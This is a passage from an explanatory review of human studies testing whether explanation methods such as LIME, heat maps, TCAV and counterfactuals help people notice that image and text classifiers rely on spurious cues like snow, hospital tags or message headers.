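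The two rows of the table measure different things. After the explanations, 25 of the 27 students mentioned the snow and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one student mentioned the snow and still trusted it. Before the explanations, 17 students distrusted the classifier but only 12 mentioned snow, so at least five had some other reason, possibly its two mistakes in ten predictions.

### Why the snow was easy to find

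Snow is easy to recognize as a spurious feature because it fills a large part of the photograph, everyone has a word for it, and people need no training to know that a husky in snow is still a husky. A bright patch at the edge of an X-ray is harder, because a doctor has to work out what it is and whether it could matter. A slight blur is harder still, because users may not think of it unless someone tells them to.

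The two mistakes also helped the students a great deal. The classifier's answer matched the snow in all ten photographs but the animal in only eight, so a careful student could identify snow as the cue without any explanation, and 12 of them suggested it. Overseers rarely get such a convenient sample. At the first hospital, where the knee model is wrong on 5 per cent of images, an engineer who looks at ten random images has only a 9 per cent chance of seeing two or more mistakes.

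The students' training also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues chose people familiar with spurious correlations because the task required it, and asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart. Someone who only has to accept or override a model's diagnosis has less reason to ask what the model based it on.

The experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. By the second round, the students had already spent time on the same ten images and had tried to say what the classifier was using. Some of the 13 or more who then began to mention snow might have done so without the explanations, so the true effect of LIME is probably smaller than the difference in the table.

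The experiment also had no sound model, so it gives no false-alarm rate and cannot show how much of the change in trust came from sensitivity and how much from criterion. The share of students who distrusted the classifier rose from 63 to 89 per cent after they saw explanations. If the same students would have distrusted 20 per cent of sound classifiers before seeing explanations and 52 per cent afterwards, their d′ would be the same both times, and the explanations would only have made them more suspicious. Suspicion alone probably does not account for the result, however, because students mentioned snow, and a generally suspicious student would have no particular reason to name the right cue.

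### Choosing between two text classifiers

The same paper reports a study in which general suspicion could not help, because participants had to choose between two classifiers. Both sorted texts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and both were trained on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. LIME showed that the first classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. For the second classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words from the training data by hand. They then tested both classifiers on new data, 819 web pages on each subject.

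| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had the higher test score. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had only a basic knowledge of religion. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six documents with up to six highlighted words each, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The study tested two ways of explaining predictions, LIME and a simpler method that removes influential words one by one, and two ways of choosing documents, submodular pick and random selection. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants, and in each one most people chose the cleaned classifier. They did best with LIME and submodular pick, choosing correctly 89 per cent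 of the time according to *Why should I trust you?* (2016), a blog post that shares the paper's title.

A forced choice between two models is easier than judging one alone, because the person can compare them. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a person who chooses correctly 89 per cent of the time has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, that person would judge single models correctly about 81 per cent of the time. This estimate applies to only one pair of classifiers, since everyone judged the same two. A person can also choose the better model without approving it. The cleaned classifier was still wrong on 31 per cent of the web pages, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

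In another study, Mechanical Turk workers tried to repair the original classifier by marking words it should not use. Ten people each marked words in ten explained documents, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each person, leaving out the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the workers knew these pages existed. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, the workers removed about 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of those words. This suggests that people without technical training could judge which words were irrelevant once an explanation showed them the words.

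Explanations may have mattered more for the newsgroup data than for the huskies, because a word in a message header is easier to miss than snow in a photo. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many mistakes in the newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems. As with the huskies, though, no group in the 2016 study did the same task without explanations.

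### Predicting what the model will answer

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) included the control groups that the husky and wolf experiment lacked. It tested six feature attribution methods, though not LIME, on 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers, and measured whether people could predict a model's answers rather than whether they trusted it.

Each participant studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They did this three times with different images. One group saw explanations while studying, and a baseline group saw none. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image independently of the model. Nobody saw explanations during the tests, because an explanation can reveal the model's answer. An explanation method's utility score is the accuracy of the people who studied with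 it, divided by the accuracy of the baseline group.

The first of three tasks used a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, as in the 2016 experiment. The second used a model that sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape. The third used a standard image classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal tasks, the model misclassified half of the images shown, so a person who named the correct animal each time would predict only half of the model's answers.

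| Explanation seen while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Map unrelated to the model (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

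For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly. The baseline group predicted about 62 per cent of the model's answers, and the Grad-CAM group about 82 per cent. This supports the main result of 2016 with a proper comparison, and the control group's score suggests that having a map does not help by itself. Different methods did best on the leaves. Grad-CAM produces coarse maps, which suit a background, while Saliency scores single pixels and may suit leaf veins better. An overseer who does not yet know the spurious feature cannot know which kind of map will show it best.

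No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a highlighted ear, for example, could mean that the model used the ear's shape, size or colour. When the highlighted parts of both animals look alike, people learn little from the map. The researchers measured this similarity with a program that approximates human judgements, and found that maps were generally less useful when the highlighted parts were more alike. But Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves, even though the parts it highlighted there were as alike as any in the fox task. Since the study covered only three tasks and six methods, the explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

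The standard automatic test of faithfulness removes the most highlighted pixels and records how far the model's score drops. In Colin and colleagues' data, methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. A good result on the test is therefore weak evidence that an overseer will notice the cue. Testing whether people can predict the model's output is also limited, because a person can learn to answer "wolf" for every snowy picture without judging the snow irrelevant or objecting to the model.

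Concept-based explanations might do better than heat maps if heat maps fail because they do not show what the model used. *CRAFT* (2022) introduced a method for finding recurring visual concepts inside a model and showing examples of each. On Colin and colleagues' test it scored 1.53 for huskies and wolves, higher than any heat map, but only 0.87 for the foxes. The gain did not hold when *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 465 participants and adapted sets of images. CRAFT scored 0.89 for huskies and wolves, while VisionLogic's own method, which blurs a region to check that it supports the concept, scored 1.25. Again no method beat the baseline on the foxes. The two tests are not fully comparable, since people without explanations predicted about 86 per cent of the answers for the foxes in the later test and 60 per cent in the earlier one. Each method also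 got its best score for huskies and wolves in a test run by its own developers.

Studies of this kind are slow and hard to scale. Some researchers now use language models in place of the human participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these language models can predict a model's answers without using the explanations. When they do, their predictions give no evidence that the explanations would help a person.

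### From a few explanations to a claim about the model

The students in the 2016 experiment saw ten explanations and inferred a general rule about how the classifier labelled photographs. They were right. Ribeiro and colleagues had built the classifier to follow that rule and had checked that it did on 60 more photographs. The ten cases alone would be weak evidence. Even if they had been a random sample, a rule that held for only three photographs in four would fit all ten about 6 per cent of the time.

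In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) examined how wrong such conclusions can be. They used SHAP, an attribution method, to study a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" received a score of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1, and "for" received −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model gives great weight to strongly positive words and ignores words like "for".

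To test this conclusion, Zhou and colleagues turned it into a rule predicting that every word more positive than "memorable" has a score between 0.48 and 1. They then measured three properties of the rule.

- **Coverage** is the share of all words to which the rule applies, here 1.6 per cent.
- **Validity** is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range, here 3.1 per cent.
- **Sharpness** is the chance that the score of a random word falls outside the range, here 99.8 per cent. A range that includes almost every possible score is nearly always right but says very little.

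The conclusion was precise but almost always false. To make it true 90 per cent of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which allows a strongly positive word to have no effect. The belief about common function words was true more often but still unreliable, since only 64 per cent of them scored between −0.05 and 0.05.

Looking at more cases helped less than expected. Zhou and colleagues derived rules from 1, 10 or 30 reviews in several ways. With ten reviews, only one rule, about function words and based on randomly chosen reviews, had a validity above 80 per cent. Rules that began from a belief about how the model ought to work generally had low validity. Submodular pick showed a wider variety of words, but rules based on its choices were usually less valid than those from random reviews, because it under-represents common words. It is good for finding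 out that a model sometimes uses a strange word, but not for learning how the model usually behaves.

Zhou and colleagues reached a validity of about 90 per cent for the whole vocabulary with nine rules, which took them about three hours to write. Ranges of the same width would have been right about 75 per cent of the time by chance, so they call even this understanding crude.

An overseer can refuse to approve the wolf classifier if a few faithful explanations show that it relies on snow. She does not need a rule about the whole model or the exact frequency with which it relies on snow. She needs much more evidence to approve it, because she has to accept a claim about inputs she has not seen.

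## Detecting a cue that the user has not been told about

In the husky study, snow filled a large part of the photographs, and the researchers asked the students what the classifier was using. The engineer who receives the knee model has no such conspicuous cue, and nobody has asked her what the model uses or told her that there is a spurious feature to find. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help in her situation, first with automatic measurements and then with 200 people.

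### Building models that rely on a cue

Adebayo and colleagues made the faulty models themselves so that they would know in advance what was wrong with each one. The models sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of growth, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The researchers added a cue to every training image of one class. The cue was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, the tag appeared on every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class and on no others, so a model could identify that class from the tag alone.

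A model trained on such images might still ignore the cue, so the researchers measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took images that did not carry the cue and that the model did not assign to the target class, meaning the class that had the cue in training. They added the cue and counted how often the model switched to the target class:

spurious score = P(model answers "target class" with the cue added, given that it answered something else without the cue)

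Suppose a model assigns none of 200 untagged hand X-rays to the pre-puberty class. If adding the tag switches 176 of them to that class, the score is 176 / 200, or 0.88. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues in every class.

The study therefore compares extreme cases. A model that changed its output on 80 of the 200 images would score 0.4 and belong to neither group, though a hospital would want to know about it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a "sound" model may also rely on a fourth cue that nobody tested.

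An engineer can calculate this score without any heat map, but only for a cue that she already suspects.

### Three measures for heat maps

The researchers tested four feature attribution methods, all of which start from the gradient, or how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. They compared the resulting heat maps with a standard measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

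- **Known-signal detection** compares the faulty model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the faulty model's map of an untagged image with a sound model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because someone who sees only untagged images would notice nothing odd about the faulty model.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' maps of the same tagged image. A high value is bad, because the sound model then looks faulty. A variant compares the sound model's map with the ideal map of the tag.

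These are the values for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

In the first row, the maps highlighted the tag when the image carried it and the viewer knew to look for it. But known-signal detection for the blurred background was between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three collections, so the maps barely showed that cue even to someone who knew about it.

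### Why an untagged image reveals little

A simplified model might score arthritis as 5 × tag + gap, where "tag" is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it is not, and "gap" measures the narrowing between the bones. The tag adds 5 points and probably decides the answer when it is present, but on an untagged image the answer depends entirely on the gap. If the engineer applies a method such as LIME to an untagged image, greying out the empty corner will change nothing, so the map will centre on the joint. The map will be faithful for that image, but the model will appear to the engineer to judge the joint as a doctor would.

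Gradient methods could in principle highlight the empty corner, because they measure how the model's output would change if the pixels there changed slightly. But slightly brightening a few pixels does not produce the letters "MGH", so the highlighting may be faint or hard to recognise.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, yet three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three collections. Those scores indicate weak similarity, so the faulty and sound models' maps of untagged images looked quite different. That difference would be a warning sign only if the maps from two sound models were more similar, and the measure does not include that comparison. Even then, the engineer has only one model, so she would have to recognise its maps as abnormal without a sound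 model's maps for comparison.

She also has to choose the right class to explain, because a heat map shows what influenced the score for one class. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class associated with the cue. To check for the tag, she therefore needs a tagged image and a map for the pre-puberty class, and she would have little reason to choose that combination unless she already suspected the tag.

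### Why maps highlight a tag that the model ignores

The last row of the table shows that a sound model's map of a tagged image also resembles the ideal map of the tag. The resemblance was even closer for the dog photographs, where the sound model's maps scored 0.76 against the ideal map with the Gradient method and the faulty model's scored 0.71. A viewer who rejected a model whenever its map highlighted the tag would reject sound and faulty models about equally often, so her sensitivity (d′) would be close to zero.

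The methods are part of the cause. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) replaced the weights in the upper layers of a trained network with random numbers, which destroys what those layers have learned. The maps from Guided Backprop and several related methods hardly changed. Such maps must depend largely on the image itself, so a tag with sharp white letters on a dark background probably stands out in them whether or not the model relies on it. This would also explain why Guided Backprop had the highest value in every row of the table, including the rows where a high value is bad.

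The highlight may also reflect a real influence but exaggerate it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes models that recognise emotion in speech, one of which was trained on recordings with planted coughs. The explanations correctly marked the cough as the most important moment for that model. But they also gave the cough some importance for a model trained on clean recordings, probably because those recordings contained very few coughs and the model reacted slightly to the unfamiliar sound. An image model that doesn't rely on a tag may similarly react to it a little. Since software commonly rescales each heat map to run from 0 to 1, a small influence can look as bright as a large one.

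### Testing a named concept with TCAV

A concept-based explanation avoids some of these problems because it gives a number for a whole class. The method that Adebayo and colleagues tested is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced. To test whether a model uses the hospital tag to recognise the pre-puberty class, the engineer would do the following:

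1. Collect some images with a tag and some random images. Kim and colleagues got results with as few as 30 images of a concept.
2. Run them all through the model and record the activations, which are the numbers that one layer of the network produces for each image.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, points from "no tag" towards "tag".
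4. For each image x in the pre-puberty class, calculate whether a small step in the direction v would raise the model's score for that class.
5. Report the share of images for which it would.

In symbols, the sensitivity of one image is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of activations and h is the class score that the rest of the network computes from them. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which S(x) is positive. If a step towards "tag" raises the score for 372 of 400 pre-puberty images, the TCAV score is 0.93.

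Any set of images yields some direction v, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores differ consistently from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) recommends comparing the score with the average score of random directions, which is often very close to 0.5. A concept's score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that raises every image's score by a trivial amount gets a 1.

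Kim and colleagues tested heat maps on 50 people. Using the maps, they correctly identified which of two concepts mattered more to the model only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

In the automatic tests by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, and it raised no false alarms about sound models. It did not detect reliance on the blur. When they tested only the concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores for a faulty model were statistically indistinguishable from those for a sound one. Even a doctor who tests every clinically sensible concept will therefore get reassuring results from a model that relies on the tag.

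The third kind of explanation ranked the training images by their influence on the model's answer for a given image. If a person chose a tagged image, she could notice that a faulty model's most influential training images included more tagged ones. But a common measure of ranking quality, the share of top images from the same class as the given image, also rose when the model was faulty, because every tagged training image belonged to one class. Adebayo and colleagues warn of illusory confidence, because the explanation looks more coherent when the model is worse.

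### The blinded study

Measuring heat maps cannot show how people use them, so Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people to judge models that sort dogs by breed. Thirty were machine learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, 50 had major familiarity with the subject, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals and did not tell the others. Participants saw a model's predictions with SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, except in a control condition that showed only the predictions. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

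The table gives the median ratings. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the control condition, as reported in the paper.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4† | 4† | 3† | 3 |
| TCAV | 4† | 3 | 3† | 2† |
| Influential training images | 3† | 3 | 3† | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

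Only the group that knew about possible spurious signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. No other group's median fell below the midpoint of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who do not know what to look for.

The explanations were of some use to uninformed participants, although that conclusion is fair about rejection. Without an explanation, these participants gave both the faulty model and the sound one a 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they still gave the sound model a 4 but lowered the faulty one to 3. They had apparently noticed something, but not enough to reject the model. Participants shown influential training images gave both models a 3, which looks like general suspicion.

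The evidence that TCAV served informed people better than SmoothGrad did is also weaker than it seems. The median gap between the sound and the faulty model was one point with both methods. The TCAV group rated both models one point lower, which in signal detection terms is a difference in criterion. The criterion matters a great deal for an approval decision, since a rating of 2 leads to a refusal and a 3 may not. But the medians are weak evidence that TCAV makes people better at telling faulty models from sound ones. They do not establish that the two methods are equal either, because SmoothGrad's result for the faulty model was not significant.

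Oddly, informed participants who saw no explanations preferred the faulty model, rating it 4 and the sound one 3. They could judge the models only by their predictions, so their preference would be reasonable if the faulty model made fewer visible mistakes on the images they saw.

### How far the result reaches

Almost half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and someone who has never seen a TCAV score may not know how to use one. The use of dogs is another limit, because most people can tell a pug from a Saint Bernard, so participants could check the answers themselves. The engineer cannot do this with knee X-rays, and she also lacks the knowledge to judge some cues irrelevant, so X-rays might well produce worse results. Radiologists might do better than the participants because they know their hospital's tags, or worse because they have learned to ignore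 them, as people do with variables they believe are unrelated.

A rating from 1 to 5 is also hard to interpret. A 3 can mean that the person suspects a particular cue but thinks the model is still usable, or that she has no idea. Reporting only the median loses more information, because half of a group could reject a model outright while the median stayed at 3. Counting how many people named the cue in their reasons, as in the husky study, would separate those who noticed it from those who were only cautious.

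Real overseers usually know more than one of the study's groups and less than the other. A hospital's engineer may know that models elsewhere have relied on tags, scanner types and patient positioning, but not whether hers does. The study suggests that a list of such cues is useful because she can test for each one, though it won't help with a cue that nobody has thought of.

### What people based their judgements on

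The 2020 study by the same group had already found that people hesitated over a model that relied on a spurious feature. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80 per cent of whom had experience with machine learning, and asked them to imagine they were quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dogs of four breeds at a time, with the model's answers and heat maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell.

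One faulty model was trained on photographs in which each dog breed had its own background. For example, every beagle stood in front of a canyon, and every Great Pyrenees stood in snow. A second model was trained on random labels, and a third had a scrambled last layer. In another test, a sound model had to classify breeds that were not in its training data.

| Heat map | Sound model | Relies on backgrounds | Trained on random labels |
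|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the models that gave wrong answers. When asked why, they overwhelmingly cited the wrong breed names and seldom mentioned the heat maps. The model that relied on backgrounds was the only faulty one whose answers looked right, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training ones. Participants had to judge it by the maps, and their ratings varied widely. When the maps came from Integrated Gradients, participants rated it slightly higher on average than the sound model (3.05 compared with 2.81).

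With each type of map, most people said it did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some still recommended the model, even though the spurious feature was on the screen. They may have thought that a canyon was an acceptable clue, distrusted the map instead of the model, or seen no reason to reject a product that gave the right answers. The study does not separate these explanations, but it does show that measuring only whether people notice an odd highlight will overestimate how often they act on it.

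Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 2 in 2020 and 3 in 2022. The spurious feature may have been easier to see in 2020, because the participants were more experienced and a background takes up more of a photograph than the tag or stripe used in 2022. Adebayo and colleagues also suggest that people relied on the labels because they knew the breeds. With an unfamiliar task, they might pay more attention to the maps or just trust the model.

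### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain far more information than people get out of them. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a sound model.

For each cue, the researchers trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones to recognise simple shapes. The cue was a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image. They trained a second classifier to tell faulty models from sound ones, using explanations of 70 of each, and tested it on the remaining 60 models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on these unseen models, so 50 per cent means it found nothing useful in the explanations.

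Suppose a bright corner appears in 90 per cent of the maps from faulty models and 10 per cent of those from sound ones. The best possible classifier that sees only the corner is right 90 per cent of the time. The difference between the two groups of maps, measured as Jensen–Shannon divergence from information theory, is 0.53 bits, on a scale from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues show that a perfectly trained classifier's average error, in bits, equals 1 minus this divergence. Real classifiers fall short of this, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

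The table gives the range of accuracies across the three cues. "Unaffected images" do not have the cue and belong to a class whose training images never had it.

| Explanation | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unaffected images | 3D scenes, all images | 3D scenes, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
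| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

The classifier almost never made a mistake on the 3D scenes, even with heat maps of unaffected images. Cardozo and colleagues report that a person would see no obvious sign of a fault in these maps.

They also criticise the 2022 measures. In an artificial test, they replaced the heat maps with pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, where a high value is supposed to be good, while the second classifier's accuracy fell to 51 per cent. High visual similarity can therefore be meaningless without a baseline. The similarity measures also use different units for heat maps, concepts and training images, so, unlike accuracy, they cannot rank the three.

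### Information that is present but not perceptible

A program can detect differences that people cannot see. Suppose that heat maps have 64 × 64 pixels, and that a faulty model's maps are on average 0.5 per cent dimmer than a sound model's, while the brightness of each pixel varies randomly by about 10 per cent. No viewer could see the difference. But a program that averages all 4,096 pixels reduces the random variation by a factor of 64, to about 0.16 per cent. The difference is then about 3.2 times the variation, which gives the program a sensitivity (d′) of 3.2, and it would classify about 95 per cent of the maps correctly.

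Even someone who could measure the brightness exactly would have to know that dimmer maps come from faulty models. The second classifier learned such facts from 140 models, some with known faults and some with none. An overseer usually has one model and has never seen a labelled collection of faulty ones. In terms of the lens model, a high Explainer Divergence Score means that the best possible weighting of the signs would predict the fault well, but people may be unable to see the signs or may not know how to weigh them.

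The two papers are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues found that people do not use these explanations to reject faulty models, and Cardozo and colleagues found that the explanations differ in ways a program can learn.

It is unclear how useful this is for detecting unknown cues, because Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cue, using models that relied on that cue. Whoever trained the classifier had to know about the stripe, even though the overseer did not. Anyone who can build 100 models that rely on a stripe can also add the stripe to some images and calculate a spurious score, which is much less work. A convincing test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on squares and noise, then test it on models that rely on stripes. If it passed, a hospital could use such a program to screen models before a person reviews them. Even then, a label of "faulty"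 would not identify the cue, and the reviewer would have to find it before she could judge whether it was irrelevant.

### Methods that suggest the cue

Some newer methods try to show people cues they don't already know about. One early approach, ACE, cuts images into segments and tests groups of similar segments as concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts in advance. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their own images, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25 per cent of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

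Counterfactual explanations can also reveal an unsuspected cue. If the only visible difference between the original image and the altered one is a new tag in the corner, the viewer can notice it without having thought of tags beforehand. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that the change must not be too subtle and should ideally involve a single concept. This is difficult because the smallest change that flips a model's answer is often a barely visible pattern of noise. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) combines counterfactual images with feedback from a teacher, who judges the changes. It reports that this method, without prior knowledge of the spurious feature, corrected models better than rival methods on five datasets.

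*DEXTER* (2025) instead generates images and text that describe what a classifier responds to. For the class "dog sled", none of the five most important features included a sled, a result that a person can understand at once. The study's 100 participants judged how well the generated images matched the regions that the classifier attended to. They did not have to decide whether to approve the classifier, so we don't know whether they would have rejected it.

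## Comparing forms of explanation on images with known biases

To compare explanations fairly, researchers need to know how much each attribute of an image influences the model. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated every image by computer, so they could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the model's output. They then gave each of 240 people one of three forms of explanation and asked which attributes the model used. The simplest form, a grid of example images, did about as well as the better of the other two.

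### Artificial animals

The images show two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. One pair of legs sits towards the middle of the body in Peeky and further out in Stretchy. The generator stores the position of these legs as a number from 0 to 1, and an animal with a value between 0.48 and 0.52 is equally likely to be either species. The generator also controls the animal's colour (red to blue), the shape of its blocks (cubes to spheres), its posture and the background colour.

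Only the legs define the species, but Sixt and colleagues also linked colour and block shape to it. Among the ambiguous animals, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a model could gain accuracy by using colour. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but block shape did not help classify the ambiguous animals. Background and posture varied independently of the species.

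The researchers trained a network on these images and then changed one attribute at a time. They recorded how often the network's answer flipped and how much of the change in its score a linear fit on the attribute explained (R²).

| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.00 |
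| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 |

The researchers counted legs, colour and shape as relevant to the model, and background and posture as irrelevant. The distinction between shape and posture is a fine one, because bending the body flipped almost as many answers as changing its shape did. But changing the shape tended to push the score in a consistent direction, while bending pushed it either way at random.

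### Three ways to show what the model uses

The baseline was a grid of 50 images that showed only the model's inputs and outputs. Its five columns ranged from images classified as Peekies with high certainty, through "unsure", to images classified as Stretchies with high certainty. Sixt and colleagues note that people often find real biases by looking at inputs and outputs. For example, Twitter's users discovered that its image-cropping algorithm favoured white people.

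The second group saw counterfactual explanations from an invertible network, which can run backwards from its internal features to an image. The network turns an image x into a list of features z = φ(x) and calculates a score:

f(x) = wᵀz + b

The sign of the score decides the species. Adding a multiple α of the weights w to the features raises the score by αwᵀw, and running the network backwards produces the matching image:

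x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

If wᵀw is 4 and an animal has a score of −2, setting α to 1 raises the score to +2, and the resulting picture shows an animal that the model assigns to the other species. Each row of the grid showed one animal altered this way to reach different scores.

The third group saw concept-based explanations. A program looked for recurring patterns in the network's activations and kept the five that correlated most with the score. Participants saw example images for each pattern, with the corresponding regions highlighted. These correlations were only between 0.21 and 0.34, so even a participant who understood the concepts could learn little from them about the model's answers. The concepts also had no names, unlike those that a person chooses for TCAV.

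The participants, who all had academic degrees, watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then answered "relevant" or "irrelevant" to five questions, such as whether the animal's colour was relevant to the system, and gave a reason each time. The researchers analysed 192 people's answers after excluding participants who had misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their reasons.

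| Attribute (right answer) | Example grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals had no significant advantage over the grid overall. They helped people recognise that the model used legs and colour, but made them more likely to think it used the background. In a rough signal detection analysis that counts calling a relevant attribute relevant as a hit, d′ is about 1.8 for the grid and 2.0 for the counterfactuals, while the criterion falls from about 0.1 to −0.3. Some of the improvement on colour may therefore reflect a greater readiness to call any attribute relevant.

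The counterfactuals misled some people about the background by changing it slightly, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty-one people noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the model used the background. The size of a visible change can also mislead, because the counterfactuals changed shape by 0.62 and colour by only 0.44, although colour influenced the model more. They also changed at least three attributes at once, whereas a counterfactual should ideally change only one.

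People shown the concepts did much worse than guessing, and 81 per cent thought the background was relevant. Many had expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently. When the highlighting covered the whole animal, they couldn't tell whether it represented colour, shape or posture. This explains why people were confused, but doesn't fully explain why they did so much worse than chance.

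People had trouble finding the colour bias in the grid partly because they looked for a rule without exceptions. One participant reasoned that if colour mattered, all the animals of one species would have the same colour. Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias. An engineer looking at a grid of knee X-rays could make the same mistake, since a single untagged image among the confident "arthritis" predictions would seem to disprove that the model relies on the tag.

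The design also favoured the grid, because the model used every attribute that varied with the species in the data. If the model had ignored shape, clear Peekies would still have had cubic blocks and the grid would have looked almost the same, so most people would probably still have called shape relevant. Changing only the shape would have shown that the model ignored it.

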